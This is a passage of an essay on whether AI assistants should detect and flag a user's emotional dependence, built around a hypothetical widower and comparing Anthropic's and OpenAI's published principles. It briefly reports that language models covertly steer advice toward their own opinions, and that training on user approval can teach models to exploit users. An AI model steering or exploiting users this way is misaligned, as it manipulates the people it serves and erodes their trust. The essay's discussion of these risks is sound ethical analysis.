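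Permission to quietly steer people for their own good would also be hard to police. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions. An outsider who saw only the replies would struggle to tell that steering from the protective kind.

So the company should tell him, but that could hurt him too. "We have detected signs of emotional over-reliance" would be awful to read eight weeks after a funeral. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a paper about inferring people's motives from their interactions, lists being "perceived" by an AI among the risks of its system and calls for research on when it is appropriate to voice an insight.

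Much of the hurt comes from the label, which the assistant can leave out. It could say, "We've talked every night this month. Is there anyone else you like to talk to about her?" Peter can check whether the first sentence is true, and he can ignore the question if he wants. Some people would still find it intrusive, and repeating it every night would imply the label anyway, so the assistant has reason to ask once and drop the subject if he doesn't take it up.

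Less warmth may also harm lonely people. Kirk and colleagues' results for their coldest model give some evidence for this, and some of the dependent users in the Claude study had little other support left. If Peter has nobody else, a colder assistant takes something from him without replacing it.

The usual objection to a warm assistant is that a companion that never tires may keep a user from looking for anyone else. That could be true, but it is a reason for the assistant to talk about other people, which it can do warmly. For example, it could ask a user who sings in a choir what the choir is singing this term. It would be a mistake to assume that coldness is safe just because warmth has risks.

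Peter also never agreed to be assessed. When he writes that he misses his wife, he expects the assistant to take that into account in its answer, but he doesn't expect a second program to score the message for dependence. *Behavior Latticing* recommends explicit consent, user control over what the system collects, and openness about how its inferences affect what people see. But people who depend heavily on an assistant may be the least willing to agree to be assessed.

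It would help with this if a company asked every new user, before any attachment forms, whether they would like the assistant to mention it if they start using it a lot at night. Nobody has to feel singled out, and the assistant can later remind people who said yes of their choice. This would miss the people who say no. A company that assesses them anyway has to defend overriding an explicit refusal, which is much harder than defending a failure to ask.

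The last objection is that a company could use the system for its own benefit, because a system that finds dependent users also finds the customers who are least likely to cancel. The company would know that Peter is lonely, accepts advice readily and has £180,000 to invest. It could use this to choose when to raise his subscription price or whom to show an advertisement for a fund. Exploitation could also happen without the company intending it, since training a model on users' approval can teach it to exploit them.

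Doctors and financial advisers also learn about their clients' weaknesses, and we expect them to use that knowledge for the client, not to know less. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* applies the same standard to engagement, meaning how much people use a product. A fiduciary assistant could still aim for engagement, but only where that served the user's interests.

OpenAI has made a promise of this kind, saying that it intends to optimise for benefit to users and not for revenue or time spent in the product. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes some of the company's public commitments as going beyond "directly measurable model behavior" to cover what it is trying to achieve in training. Outsiders can't confirm such a commitment by testing the model's replies. They would need to see what the company rewards in training and who inside it can look up the flags. Until a company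 allows that, not creating flags is the safest option.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Both companies have published principles that bear on Peter, though neither set was written for him.

The constitution accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and that is fine. It is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is bad for them. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution recommends giving it while showing that it matters for them to have other good sources of support.

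This suits Peter's evening conversations well, since it doesn't ask Claude to be colder. But Claude has to judge what Peter would endorse. He would say tonight that he is glad of the conversations, but in two years he might say that they saved him, or that he wishes someone had sent him back to the choir. Asking him might not settle it, because people can sincerely approve of something that is misleading them, as users' ratings of their conversations with Claude showed.

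OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Two of the new version's five main values are human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on.

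The new Spec addresses the risk of paternalism more openly than the constitution's test of reflection might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model may point out something a user has overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

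One of the Spec's examples is close to Peter's situation, but with lower stakes. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the model would violate the Spec by either placing the order without comment or flatly refusing. The model should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little.

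If Peter had said in April, "Don't let me do anything with this money before the autumn", the same reply would suit him in June, because it reminds him of his own decision and leaves him free to change it. But Peter never said that, so the example doesn't settle how hard the assistant should push. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake is a sensible example, but a user who has left no instructions is a harder case and probably a more common one.

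The Japanese report adds two rules that can conflict. The model should encourage users' relationships with other people, as far as this fits their goals, and should not replace those relationships. It should also not respond to a request for help with an unwanted lecture. Under these rules, the model could ask a user about the choir but should not lecture them about isolation every night.

OpenAI's August version had sections telling the model to be warm and to love humanity. The October version drops them along with most other guidance on style, leaving style largely to users' preferences. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style. Under the new version, Peter will probably get whatever manner he seems to like. Newsroom America notes that the model should still approach questions objectively and not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.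 If Peter clearly hopes to hear that the fund is safe, that rule protects him better than any change in warmth would.

The two documents would therefore usually lead to similar replies. Anthropic lets its model infer more freely that dependence is harming someone, while OpenAI insists more strongly that such an inference is only a guess. OpenAI's caution seems right for a man who may simply be grieving, but Anthropic's wording gives the model a clearer reason to speak up when someone has dropped every friend over a year and says all is well.

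OpenAI's Spec and Anthropic's constitution both describe how the companies intend their models to behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic warns that Claude's replies might not always live up to the constitution.

### Tonight's message and a lasting profile

One night Peter writes, "I'll just put it all in tomorrow. I can't face thinking about it any more." An assistant that suggests waiting is responding to what he said, so it doesn't need a score or a file on him. If it has misunderstood him, he can say so in his next message and the assistant can correct itself.

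A company could instead store a note on his account that reads "bereaved, overtrusting, moderately dependent". The note might lead to the same suggestion that night, but it would still be there when he asked for a recipe in October or help with a complaint the following spring. He may not know the note exists, and if he doesn't, he can't correct it.

Notes like this also go out of date. Suppose that every three months, half of the people who are still too attached recover, and none of them relapse. Of the notes that were right at the start, only one in 16 would still be right after a year. If only one in eight was right at the start, one in 128 of all the original notes would still be right. A company can keep its notes current only by continuing to assess everyone.

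A deeper doubt is whether to sort people into vulnerable and ordinary users at all. Natali Helberger and colleagues, in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), argue that digital products can make anyone vulnerable at times, because companies design the setting in which people choose and can learn when each person is easiest to influence. *Adaptive Capitulation* similarly treats vulnerability as arising in a situation rather than as a fixed trait. Peter, for example, was perhaps sceptical and sociable in January. On this view, regulators and companies should look first at the design, such as whether an assistant sounds certain about a fund when it has little information on it.

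This doesn't make everyone equally vulnerable, and Helberger's argument is compatible with giving some people extra help. Peter does need more care this spring than most people. But the argument suggests tying the help to the situation. An assistant can slow down whenever someone mentions a recent death and a large sum of money in the same conversation, without deciding what sort of person they are.

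A serious weakness of responding only to the present message is that it misses dependence that builds up slowly. An assistant that forgets every conversation can't detect that a user mentioned his choir every week until May and then never again.

Memory can fill some of this gap without a hidden score. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the new Model Spec's section on memory. Under the Spec, the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference, and should not use a memory merely because it is available. If users ask how it used their context, it should answer fully and accurately. It should also respect the setting in which it learned something. For example, if a user has told it that she is pregnant, it should not mention this in a draft to her colleagues.

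Under those rules, an assistant could remember that Peter sings in a choir, because he told it, and ask him about it in June. It could show him how many nights he had used it that month. It would have no reason to store the conclusion that he is dependent. If he asked why it had brought up the choir, it could give him the true reason, which he would recognise.

Some users will want more than this. A person who has struggled with compulsive use before might ask an assistant to watch for the pattern over months and say something when it returns. That requires a lasting record, including inferences about the person's state of mind, which is fine if the user asked for it, can read it and can delete it. Like the request about the sweets, the record holds the assistant to a decision the user made, and the user can still go against that decision.
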